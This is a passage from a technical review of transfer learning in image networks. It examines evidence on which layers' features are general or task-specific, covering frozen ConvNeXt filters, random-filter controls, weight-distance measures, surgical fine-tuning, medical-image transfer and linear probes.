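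Babaiee and colleagues also copied filters between architectures. With ImageNet as the source and Pets as the target, accuracy was 11 points higher with filters from ConvNeXt-Tiny than with filters from ConvNeXt-Femto, and 10.5 points higher with filters from ConvNeXt-Large. Filters from HorNet, a separable network with a very different block, added between 2.8 and 7.3 points, depending on HorNet's size. When the source model was larger, they stacked all its filters in order and took as many as they needed from the beginning. ConvNeXt-Large has 27,072 depthwise filters and Femto about 2,200, so all twelve of Femto's layers received filters from roughly the first seven of Large's 36 layers. The experiment shows that filters from the early layers of a large network work well throughout a small one, but it barely tests the large network's deep filters.

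### The frozen pointwise layers

If the depthwise filters are interchangeable, the specialisation could be in the pointwise layers. When Babaiee and colleagues froze those layers (last column of the table), accuracy fell well below that of normal training on every target except Pets, even though the layers came from a network trained on the same dataset. The drop on Food was 24 points. They suspect fragile co-adaptation, which is damage caused by the cut itself. They also saw noisier depthwise filters in these networks, a sign that training had not converged.

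One plausible reason is that pointwise weights refer to channels by position. If channel 40 carried a blurred version of some pattern in the old network, the frozen weights are tuned to a blurred version in channel 40. The new depthwise filters start from random values, so training has to match them to what the frozen weights require at each of several thousand positions. In the opposite experiment, training can adjust the pointwise weights to use whichever channels are useful.

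Layers copied from other datasets did worse again. Babaiee and colleagues list 36 such transfers, and performance dropped in every one. The caption gives the drops relative to the original models, but that contradicts the rest of the paper. The Food network would then lose 0.9 points with pointwise layers from ImageNet but 24 with its own layers, whereas the text describes the damage from own and foreign layers as similar. That description would make sense if the drops were relative to the selffer networks. In that case, the foreign layers were worse than the target's own in all 36 transfers, mostly by a few points, but by as much as 11.8 on Pets with ImageNet as the source.

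Even ImageNet's pointwise layers never matched the target's own, while its depthwise filters equalled or beat the target's own on all six datasets. This is some evidence that channel mixing is more closely tied to its task than spatial filtering is. Babaiee and colleagues decline to conclude that pointwise layers are specialised because the selffer networks trained so poorly. They are right that a further loss is hard to interpret when the baseline is broken, but this leaves the paper without a working test of the part of the network where specialisation is most likely. The claim that deep filters are general holds for the depthwise filters, but it is undecided whether the other 99% of the weights are general too.

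### Random filters as a comparison

A frozen filter can do well on a new task because it is general or because its exact shape hardly matters. Freezing untrained filters can separate these explanations. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) did this for a range of networks other than ConvNeXt, leaving the spatial filters at their random starting values and training only the remaining weights, including all 1 × 1 convolutions. Babaiee and colleagues did not run this test on a ConvNeXt.

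The networks fell into two groups. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 and several others in the first group, including two separable networks from the MobileNet family, lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points, while ResNet-18, in the second group, lost 35.3. On CIFAR-10, the first group lost under 2 points and the second at least 16. All the networks in the first group, and none in the second, have pointwise convolutions after their spatial ones.

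Gavrikov and Keuper explain this with a short piece of algebra. If several spatial filters K_c act on the same input X and a pointwise step adds up the results with weights W_c, then

Σ_c W_c (K_c ∗ X) = (Σ_c W_c K_c) ∗ X.

The network behaves as if it had a single filter, the weighted sum of the others, and it learns that sum through W. For example, neither of the two-pixel filters (1, 2) and (2, 1) detects an edge, but subtracting the first from the second gives (1, −1), which outputs zero on a flat area and responds strongly to a step in brightness. With nine linearly independent random 3 × 3 filters, the pointwise weights can build any 3 × 3 filter.

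In a depthwise layer the identity is weaker because each filter K_c acts on its own channel X_c, so the sum can imitate a new filter only if several channels carry the same content. The pointwise layers of the previous block can learn to produce such channels, and the small losses of the MobileNets suggest that networks do something similar. Activation functions and normalisation between the depthwise and pointwise steps disturb the identity further, though ConvNeXt has only a normalisation between the depthwise step and the first pointwise one.

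To test the explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced every spatial convolution in ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, with frozen random filters and a pointwise layer, and varied the number of filters. Without the pointwise layers, the network with frozen random filters scored 37.9% on ImageNet. With them, it scored 61.3%, rising to 71.3% with eight times as many random filters and 72.5% with 64 times as many. The ordinary network, with every filter learned, scored 72.6%. These are single runs, but they clearly show that learning the spatial filters adds almost nothing when the pointwise layers have enough random filters to combine.

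This weakens the case that filters are general because they transfer well. In a network with plenty of channel mixing, filters from another task could perform as well as the target's own even if they had learned nothing useful, because random filters come close. The comparison does not carry over to ConvNeXt without some adjustment, because its filters are 7 × 7. On CIFAR-10, Gavrikov and Keuper found that the gap between random and learned filters widened considerably with filter size, though enough mixing closed it for every size they tried. Large learned filters concentrate their weight near the centre, while random ones spread it evenly, so mixing a modest number of random filters cannot produce a sharp centre. That probably explains why the Food network did 9 points worse with badly trained filters from Pets.

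Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) fill part of the gap in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*. They studied large depthwise filters in ConvNeXt and a related network, ConvMixer, and measured how the weights at different positions in a filter vary together. This pattern was similar enough across networks of different depths, widths and filter sizes that they could describe it with a formula and use the formula to generate new random filters. Networks that started from these filters did better than networks with the usual random start, in some cases even when the depthwise filters were never trained. So large random filters also seem to suffice if their weights vary together in the right way, which suggests that the particular filters in a trained network are replaceable.

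### Eight filters for every layer

In a follow-up, also from 2025, Babaiee and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient set of filters. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each 7 × 7 depthwise filter with a single number. They generated 50 candidate filters from 50 evenly spaced values of that number. They replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the nearest scaled and shifted candidate, deleted the candidates whose removal reduced accuracy least, and refined the search around the best remaining ones. Accuracy was stable until about ten candidates were left, and the search ended with eight.

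Replacing all 49,632 filters of the largest model with scaled and shifted copies of these eight lowered its accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. Eight random filters in the same role gave about 0.1%. This does not refute the random-filter argument, because the pointwise weights had been trained for the old filters and were not retrained for the new ones. The result shows only that a trained network tolerates some replacements and not others.

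The better test was to train from scratch with the eight filters frozen in every layer, so that training could change a filter only by adding a constant to it. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, against 82.5% for ordinary training. The largest of the four ConvNeXt sizes gained 0.9 points over ordinary training, while HorNet Tiny, which was not used in the search, lost half a point. With ConvNeXt-Femto, the eight filters did better than filters copied from ImageNet training on Pets (66.4% against 56.0%) and Flowers (77.7% against 73.2%), but slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

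Of the eight filters, one is a small soft blob, one is a bright centre with a darker surround, two are smooth edge detectors (horizontal and vertical), and four are finer differences between adjacent pixels. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced them with filters computed from textbook formulas for blurring and differentiation, and a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with these filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with learned filters.

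This result supports the hypothesis but is also a reason to read it narrowly. Eight fixed filters and a constant can produce only a nine-dimensional family within the 49-dimensional space of 7 × 7 filters, so the networks need only a small part of what they could learn. But what a deep filter computes also depends on its input channel, so a filter that blurs or finds edges is general only in about the way addition is, as an operation that can apply to many kinds of input.

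### How little the shapes change with depth

The largest count of filter shapes predates the hypothesis and concerns ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 publicly available networks, trained on 71 datasets for tasks from classification to image generation. They scaled each filter by its largest weight, so that only shape remained, and expressed it as a mixture of nine principal components, or basic patterns. To compare two groups of filters they drew up a histogram of the mixing coefficients for each component, P_i for one group and Q_i for the other, and computed

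D = Σᵢ aᵢ [KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)].

Here a_i is the share of the variation that component i accounts for. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical and grows as they become more different.

They found rather small shifts between layers of different depth. The shifts grew with the distance between layers, and the last tenth of the network differed most. Shifts between target tasks and between kinds of images were also small, apart from outliers such as medical images. They attributed most of the shifts to layers full of near-zero or repeated filters rather than to new filter shapes. Filter diversity fell steadily with depth, which suggests that the deep layers of these networks repeat a smaller set of patterns.

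These statistics agree with the ConvNeXt experiments but qualify them slightly, since the last layers were the most distinct and the study describes their filters as the most specialised. A histogram of shapes does not record which channel each filter reads from, so two layers could have identical histograms and compute unrelated functions of the image.

### Whole layers in ResNets

The ResNet experiment avoids most of these problems. Copying and freezing a ResNet-50 layer, as was done in 2014, also copies its channel mixing, and when all 49 convolutional layers are copied, only the classifier on top is left to train. Babaiee and colleagues used this experiment to test whether modern training, rather than separable convolution, explained ConvNeXt's good transfer. The ResNet-50 trained on man-made things kept 92.5% of its normal accuracy on natural things. Their networks scored between about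 67% and 88% on the natural classes, so this is a loss of 5 to 7 points, compared with 25 for AlexNet.

The two losses are not quite comparable, because the 25-point loss is an average over both directions of transfer and the rerun went only from man-made to natural. But the gap between them is too wide for that difference to explain. Deep layers in a modern ResNet-50 are much less tied to their classes than AlexNet's top layers were. This claim concerns complete features.

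The experiment has no selffer curve, so it does not show how much of the loss at each depth comes from the cut and how much from unsuitable features. With all 49 layers frozen, only a linear classifier remains to be trained, and in AlexNet the cut at that point barely reduced accuracy. The loss of 5 to 7 points is therefore probably due to specificity, and by the strict definition the last layers of ResNet-50 are still not fully general. At middle depths, a small total loss means that both effects are small, unless one is negative. A selffer network can beat the baseline, as it did on Pets, and such a gain would hide some specificity. The gain is unlikely to be large with more than half a million training images, since the ConvNeXt selffers stayed within 0.3 points of normal training on Food and Sketch, which have 50,000 or more.

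The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, fit the claim in the paper's title less well, because they kept far less of their accuracy, close to the level of AlexNet. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that residual connections can't be what makes ResNet-50 transfer well, since the small networks have them too. They also argue that if specialisation were inherent in convolutional networks, deeper and more accurate ones should show more of it, but they show less.

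The first lesson is sound, though residual connections might help only in combination with something else. The second doesn't follow so easily. ResNet-18 and 34 are still convolutional networks, and with all their layers frozen the cut lowers their accuracy only a little too, so their large losses are probably due to specificity. The comparison shows that specialisation depends on the network. It may depend on width rather than depth, because ResNet-18 and 34 pass 512 channels to the classifier and ResNet-50, 101 and 152 pass 2,048, which gives a classifier for animals many more features to choose from. The five networks divide exactly where the block design and the width change. Width can't be the only factor, since AlexNet's layer 7 has 4,096 units and still lost 25 points, but the experiment does not separate width, block design, depth and accuracy.

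In the last test, Babaiee and colleagues reversed the direction of freezing, copying and freezing layers of a ResNet-18 from the top downwards and retraining the ones below. They write that, by the reasoning of 2014, the result would make the later layers general and the first ones specialised, which nobody believes, and they offer this as a reductio of that reasoning. But the reversed test doesn't carry a feature from one task to the other. A frozen layer 15 on top of retrained layers 1 to 14 computes a new function of the image, and the lower layers can learn to produce the inputs it requires. When the frozen part extends down towards the first layers, few layers are left to adapt. In the 2014 test, a loss of accuracy was evidence about the features because the copied layers received the same pixels in both networks and so computed the same features in both.

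## Fine-tuning to unfamiliar images: when the first layers have to change

Both halves of ImageNet consist of photographs, so transfer between them hardly tests whether the first layers work on other kinds of images. An ultrasound scan or a clip-art drawing has different textures, contrasts and colours, and filters learned on photographs might suit it badly. On such images the early layers could be less reusable than the middle ones.

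Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*. They gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 a new classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on twelve datasets. Some held ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, birds, aircraft, flowers), while others held satellite images, paintings, clip art or lung ultrasound scans (POCUS). They measured how far fine-tuning moved each layer's weights, rather than freezing layers and recording the lost accuracy.

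### A ratio of distances

Let θ_r be a layer's random starting weights, θ_A its weights after training on ImageNet, and θ_B its weights at the solution for the new task B. The transferability of the layer is

T = D(θ_r, θ_B) / D(θ_A, θ_B),

where D is the average absolute difference between corresponding weights. A value of 1 means that ImageNet training brought the layer no closer to the solution than random numbers would have.

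Suppose a layer has four weights. They are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) at random initialization and (0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3) after ImageNet training, and fine-tuning on birds changes the pretrained weights to (0.1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.2). Two of the pretrained weights change by 0.1 and two don't change, so the mean distance D(θ_A, θ_B) is 0.05. The random weights are (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.55 from the same fine-tuned weights, so T is 0.55/0.05 = 11. If fine-tuning on ultrasound scans instead ended at (0.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.1), the pretrained weights would be 0.15 from the fine-tuned weights and the random weights 0.5, so T would be about 3.3.

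To get one value for a whole network, Chen and colleagues averaged T over all layers except the classifier. The averages ranged from 5.6 on CIFAR-100 to 106 on flowers. Pretraining cut the error rate most on datasets with a high T, and they take this as a sign that the measure is sound.

They then asked which properties of a dataset lower T. A regression on three properties (distance from ImageNet in colour and texture, variety within the dataset, and number of training images) accounted for 90% of the variation in log T, and the number of images had the strongest effect. They reason that more images contain more new patterns to learn. But every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128, or about 850 steps of gradient descent on the 1,088 flower images and about 94,000 on the largest set. Weights can drift further over a hundred times as many steps, so part of the effect of dataset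 size may come from longer training.

### The inverted U

All layers take the same number of training steps, so training length cannot explain differences between layers on the same dataset. On nearly all twelve datasets, T rose and then fell with depth, whereas the older view, that features become steadily more specific with depth, predicts that T falls from the first layer onward. The first convolution had a very low T on every dataset, including those closest to ImageNet, and the first block after it also did poorly. Without these two, T declined with depth on nine datasets, as the older view predicts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and POCUS, it showed no trend.

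Chen and colleagues explain the three exceptions by low-level image statistics. Ultrasound scans have different local patterns from photographs. The CIFAR images are photographs, but they are only 32 pixels wide, and the network was trained on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. A first-layer filter 7 pixels wide covers 3% of the width of an ImageNet image and more than a fifth of the width of a CIFAR image, so a filter that covers the edge of a cat's ear in the first can cover half the cat's head in the second.

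This is plausible for CIFAR, but their numbers fit it only loosely. Clip art was the second most distant dataset from ImageNet in colour and texture, with a gap of 6.56, and its curve still declined with depth. POCUS was by far the most distant, at 13.12, yet its average T of 53.6 was the second highest of the twelve. The satellite set had almost the same number of images as POCUS and was much closer to ImageNet, and its average T was 39.1. So the weights of the ultrasound network moved rather little overall, perhaps because it had only three classes to learn.

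The second piece of evidence comes from the gradients in each layer of the pretrained network. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and training moves weights with large gradients further. Chen and colleagues calculated the average absolute gradient in each layer on birds and flowers, and found that it was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle. Large gradients in the last layers are expected, since the classifier is new and starts from random weights. They read the large gradients in the first layers as a sign that the pretrained filters are "unfit" for the new images.

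They also compared the first layer's activations on bird photographs before and after fine-tuning. Some blurred feature maps became clearer, and the average activation rose from 0.268 to 0.284. The difference is highly statistically significant but small. It doesn't show that the network needed the change, because they did not test how much accuracy would drop with the first layer frozen.

### Moving far without needing to

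Fine-tuning moves pretrained weights so little that θ_B stays close to θ_A, so the numerator of T, the distance from θ_r to θ_B, is nearly the same for every dataset (0.55 and 0.5 in the invented example). No training run covers that distance, because θ_B comes from fine-tuning the pretrained network. In practice, T is close to the inverse of how far a layer moved, scaled by the typical size of its weights. Chen and colleagues also tried using the solution of a network trained from scratch, but set this version aside because such networks often ended at poor solutions, with only 32% accuracy on birds.

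A low T therefore shows that a layer changed, but not that it had to. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had to in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* by freezing the lowest layers while training the rest. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets, each with one test set of images like those used for fine-tuning and another of out-of-distribution images, such as tissue slides from a different hospital. Compared with training all layers, freezing the lowest ones raised average accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7% on the out-of-distribution images and from 90.2% to 91.3% on the familiar kind.

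Most of the gain came from newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Two of the seven models were ResNets, and these are the fairest comparison with Chen and colleagues. In these two, Kumar and colleagues froze the first convolution and the first group of blocks, which covers both places where T was low. Freezing these layers changed accuracy on the familiar kind of image by 0.1 points in each network and raised accuracy on out-of-distribution images by about one point.

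In the same work, Kumar and colleagues also found that the size of a layer's gradients in fine-tuning depends on how the network was pretrained, which makes large gradients harder to interpret. They pretrained one ResNet design on ImageNet with SGD, which uses one step size for all weights, and again with AdamW, which takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are consistently large. When they began fine-tuning both networks on the same images, the first layer had smaller gradients than the other layers in the SGD network and larger ones in the AdamW network.

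Chen and colleagues followed the original ResNet recipe, which uses SGD, and still found large gradients at the bottom. The two results are compatible because one is an average per weight and the other is the overall length of a layer's gradient, which grows with the number of weights. ResNet-50's first convolution has 9,408 weights, compared with 2.4 million in a single convolution near the top. Its weights can each have large gradients while the layer's overall gradient is small, so which layer "moves most" depends on which of the two measures is used.

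*Are All Layers Created Equal?* had already found in 2019 that how far a layer moves in training is only loosely related to how much the network depends on it. The test was to reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights and measure the drop in performance. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits, there was no clear relation between the distance a layer had moved and the size of the drop. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the result depended on how distance was defined. The top layers had moved far when distance was the largest change in any single weight, but resetting them did little harm. An overall distance adjusted for layer size tracked the harm better. This is somewhat reassuring for Chen and colleagues, whose D is also an average over the layer.

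### Tuning one block at a time

Fine-tuning only some of the layers is a more direct way to find out which ones have to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on a large source dataset, then froze all but one block and fine-tuned that block on a small number of labelled images from a related target dataset. They grouped the differences between source and target by where they occur. Noise or blur changes the pixels, using different kinds of vegetable for the class "vegetables" changes the features, and reversing the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 becomes class 9, changes only the link between features and labels.

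| What changed | Target dataset | Source network, unchanged | All layers tuned | Best single block tuned | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CIFAR-10, corrupted | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| Pixels | ImageNet, corrupted | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | first |
| Kinds within a class | Living-17 (animals) | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Kinds within a class | Entity-30 (mixed objects) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |
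| Labels | CIFAR-10, classes renumbered | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
| Labels | Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
| Labels | CelebA (hair colour) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

The figures are per cent accuracy on the target. Some of the gains over full fine-tuning are small, but the best block to fine-tune is later in the network when the labels change than when the pixels do.

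Lee and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network that computes vᵀφ(Bx), where B and v are the weights of the first and last layers and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the new images are x′ = Ax for some invertible matrix A. The first layer can adapt by changing from B to BA⁻¹, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, and v can stay the same. If A halves the brightness, for example, this change doubles the first layer's weights. A frozen first layer may lose information about the new images that no choice of v can recover. If instead the images stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t, the last layer can change from v to tv. Changing only B may not be enough. When all the entries of v are positive, the output can never be negative, so no B can produce the correct outputs for t = −1.

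When a photograph of a cat is corrupted, the later layers are still useful, but the first layer, learned on clean photographs, no longer suits the input. Tuning the first block works on such images because it roughly restores the inputs that the later blocks learned from. Babaiee and colleagues relied on the same mechanism when they retrained the lower layers of a ResNet beneath frozen upper ones.

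Tuning a single block has an advantage mainly because target images are scarce. Full fine-tuning can also adjust the first block, but with few images it changes the other blocks unnecessarily and loses some of what they had learned. Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to work better when data is plentiful, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 the advantage of tuning only the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as they added images. So these experiments show which layers most need to change, but not which would be best to tune on a large new dataset.

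They also tried to choose layers automatically by dividing the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and giving layers with a high ratio a higher learning rate. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets but did worse than fine-tuning only the best single block. The result gives some support to Chen and colleagues' view that a large gradient relative to the weights often suggests, but does not prove, that a layer should change.

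Whether tuning the first layer helps depends on the images available for tuning. Kumar and colleagues used the same vision transformer as Lee and colleagues on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. Lee and colleagues had a few labelled slides from the new hospital, so the first layer could adjust to its lighting, and they got the best accuracy there by tuning only that layer (95.6% against 92.3% for all layers). Kumar and colleagues tuned on slides from other hospitals, where changing the first layer could only fit it more closely to those hospitals' lighting, and they got better accuracy at the new hospital by freezing it (94.3% against 86.8% with plain SGD).

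### Transfer to medical images

Medical images are the most common practical case of a large change in pixels. A photograph usually has one clear subject, while an eye doctor looks for small red dots on the retina and a radiologist for pale patches in a lung. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays, using AUC, the chance that a diseased case gets a higher score than a healthy one. On retinas, ResNet-50 reached 96.4% from scratch and 96.7% with pretraining. Small networks built for the purpose gained at most 0.1 points from pretraining. In the 2014 experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning copied layers helped even with 645,000 target images, but both tasks came from ImageNet.

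With only 5,000 retinal images to train on, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, while the score of a network a third of its size rose from 93.6% to 93.9%. Raghu and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit for ResNet-50 arises because the network is too large for the task.

They then tried to find out where the pretrained features were in use. They used a similarity index to compare each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, in both pretrained and randomly initialized networks. Layers in the pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting point than those in the randomly initialized networks only in the lowest two stages. They also copied the lowest layers of the pretrained ResNet-50 into a new network, gave the rest random weights and counted the training steps needed to reach 91% AUC. Copying the first convolution alone gave the largest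 single reduction in steps.

A first layer may shift its weights by a noticeable fraction of their size and still give similar activations, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the inverted U, where the lowest layers were the least transferable. Raghu and colleagues also found a reason not to read too much into small weight changes. In ResNet-50 the first layer hardly changed even when it started from random weights, and its trained filters still looked like the random ones. A first layer that barely changes can mean that the network is large enough to solve the task without improving that layer.

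The first layers of their small networks did change. One network did not appear to learn any Gabor filters when trained from scratch on retinal images, and when it started from pretrained weights it erased some of the Gabor filters it had received. This is an exception to the rule that first layers always contain edge detectors, though not an unexpected one if image statistics shape first layers, as Chowers and Weiss hold. In ResNet-50, however, artificial Gabor filters generated from a formula sped up training as much as the pretrained first layer did. Even random weights helped if they had the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights in each layer, which copies the scale of the weights but none of their features.

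Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, used that last method as a control on five datasets, starting each network from pretrained weights, random weights of matching scale, or ordinary random weights. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 scored 0.800, 0.794 and 0.796 AUC respectively, which confirms the earlier result. On about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions, the dataset most like ImageNet, its average recall (the share of cases it found) was 0.795, 0.635 and 0.664, so the pretrained features mattered a great deal and matching the scale of the weights did not help. They conclude that Raghu and colleagues had studied the special case of large datasets very unlike ImageNet.

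The vision transformer DeiT-S depended more on pretraining than ResNet-50 did. On 3,662 retinal images, its score for agreement with doctors' grades was 0.894 with pretrained weights and 0.684 with random ones, against 0.888 and 0.845 for ResNet-50. Matsoukas and colleagues copied only the first n pretrained blocks of DeiT-S and gave the rest random weights of matching scale. Most of the gain came from the early blocks, and copying the first five did about as well as copying all twelve. In ResNet-50 on the smaller datasets, each additional copied layer brought a modest gain.

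These runs directly test weight distance as a measure of transferability. The transformer's first layer, which cuts images into patches, changed substantially during fine-tuning in every version of the experiment. Its weight distance would suggest that it transfers poorly, but it belongs to the part of the network where copying weights helped most. Copied weights can be a much better starting point than random ones and still need adjustment, and that need makes a layer look less transferable when it is judged by freezing or by weight distance.

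### Which layers to adapt, 2025–2026

The usual practice still follows the older view that early layers are general. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, lists gradual unfreezing among the most widely used ways of partly fine-tuning a network. In this method, engineers start with the early layers frozen and unfreeze layers from the top down. The survey calls for systematic comparisons across medical tasks, which are still missing.

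Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification*, divided an ImageNet ResNet-50 into six blocks and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose which blocks to freeze and how fast to train the others. Learning rates ranged from a tenth to ten times the normal one, and the algorithm kept and varied the settings that did best on held-out images. The search favoured the lower blocks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the upper blocks on flowers, aircraft, textures and skin lesions. Davila and colleagues note that this agrees with Lee and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 result also fits the explanation that small images have unfamiliar low-level patterns.

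On the skin lesions, which fit less well, the search trained less than 30% of the network's weights. The last convolutional block alone holds more than half of them, so the search must have frozen it, and "upper layers" can only mean the classifier and perhaps the block below the frozen one. The accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Davila and colleagues ran their five best settings for each dataset and reported the highest score. Even so, the gain on flowers was large, from 85.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 91.7%. Lee and colleagues' gradient rule did worse here than in 2022, and on textures it scored 2.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

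With larger models and harder tasks, tuning enough layers seems to matter more than choosing the right few. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained image model to estimate depth, find the orientation of surfaces, and outline objects. Tuning only the last few blocks did worse than tuning more of the network on every task except image editing. Tuning everything except the embeddings, the layers that turn the input into the network's internal form, gave the lowest depth error. Kumar and colleagues recommended a similar approach.

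*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examined where unfamiliar images reduce accuracy in a network that has not been fine-tuned. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers, were trained on the frozen activations of each layer of a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The last layers did well on flowers and CIFAR-10, but on images with altered contrast or added speckle noise, earlier layers became increasingly useful. After fine-tuning on each dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. Lee and colleagues could best correct for noise, a change in the pixels, by tuning the first block, yet here noise hurt accuracy most in the final layers of the untuned network. The layer where accuracy drops need not be the layer that has to change, since a disturbance at the input passes through every layer above it.

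## Reading each layer with a linear classifier: where transfer peaks

Copying frozen layers, as Yosinski and colleagues did in 2014, requires a full training run for every depth, and fine-tuning changes the layers being tested. A linear probe takes less compute and does not change the network. The researcher runs labelled images through a frozen, trained network, records the activations of one layer and trains a linear classifier on them. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method.

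If x is one image's row of activations, the probe computes a score for each class,

z = Wx + b,

and chooses the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. The last layer of an ordinary classifier does the same calculation, so AlexNet with layers 1 to 7 copied and frozen was in effect a probe of layer 7. A probe of any layer largely avoids the trouble that co-adaptation caused in the middle of AlexNet.

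A linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of a layer's units, so it can miss information that the layer contains. Suppose a layer has two units that are both on or both off for every cat, while exactly one is on for every dog. Together the units are enough to tell cats from dogs, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two, because the cat points (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same average as the dog points (1, 0) and (0, 1). One more layer could combine the pair into a single unit that is on for cats, and a linear classifier on that layer would make no mistakes.

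Probes therefore do badly on the layers nearest the pixels, even though the features there are the most general. Edges are useful for almost any task, but no weighted sum of edges picks out volcanoes. Alain and Bengio found in 2016 that the classes of the training task became steadily easier for probes to separate with depth. They attributed this to the network's last layer being linear, which means training has to make the classes linearly separable by the time the activations reach it.

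Training doesn't push the network to separate the classes of another dataset. A linear classifier's accuracy on those classes also rises with depth while the layers combine simple patterns into more useful ones, but it can fall later if the layers drop distinctions that the training labels don't need. Features may turn specific at the depth where this accuracy curve diverges from the one for the training classes.

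### Extractor and tunnel

In networks trained on small images, the curves can diverge at an early layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed fully connected networks (MLPs), VGGs and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but many more images. They call the lower layers the extractor and the upper ones the tunnel. The tunnel starts at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, which is 85.5% for a network that scores 90%. A stricter version uses 98%.

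| Network | Training set | Tunnel starts at layer (95% rule) | Tunnel starts at layer (98% rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In VGG-19, the separability of the training classes increases almost entirely in the first seven or eight layers. The point where this increase ends is less clear in ResNet-34, where changing the threshold by three percentage points moves it by nine layers on CIFAR-10.

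To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in later layers. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10 but different classes, so although they call the new data out-of-distribution, the fall is mostly about new classes. The first-layer changes that Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues studied in 2022 were largely about unfamiliar pixels instead.

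Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then trained new linear classifiers on the first five classes. A classifier on the output of the updated extractor reached 74.4% accuracy. When they put the tunnel from the first round of training on top of the same extractor, a classifier above the tunnel reached 56.1%, which is 18.3 points lower, although this tunnel had developed on those classes.

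The tunnel layers compress the representation. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, which counts the directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably (the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest). In VGG-19 and the MLP trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell in the tunnel to roughly the number of classes. In VGG-19, the activations for images of the same class also moved closer together, while those for different classes moved farther apart.

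The tunnel seems to consist of the layers a network has beyond those the task requires. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the MLP deeper, the tunnel still started at layer 4, so every added layer lengthened it. When they trained shorter VGGs from scratch, accuracy dropped only once the network had fewer layers than the full VGG's extractor. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on other data started to drop at an earlier layer. In VGG-19, the larger number of images in CINIC-10 made no difference.

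They also concluded, contrary to the usual view, that the tunnel works the same way for any task and that the extractor is the specific part. After the two rounds of training on five classes each, they swapped the tunnels. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel saved after the second task. This evidence is weak, because the second round started from the weights of the first and tunnel weights hardly move in training, so the two tunnels may have been almost the same. The result also depended on equal numbers of classes, since a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on the larger task.

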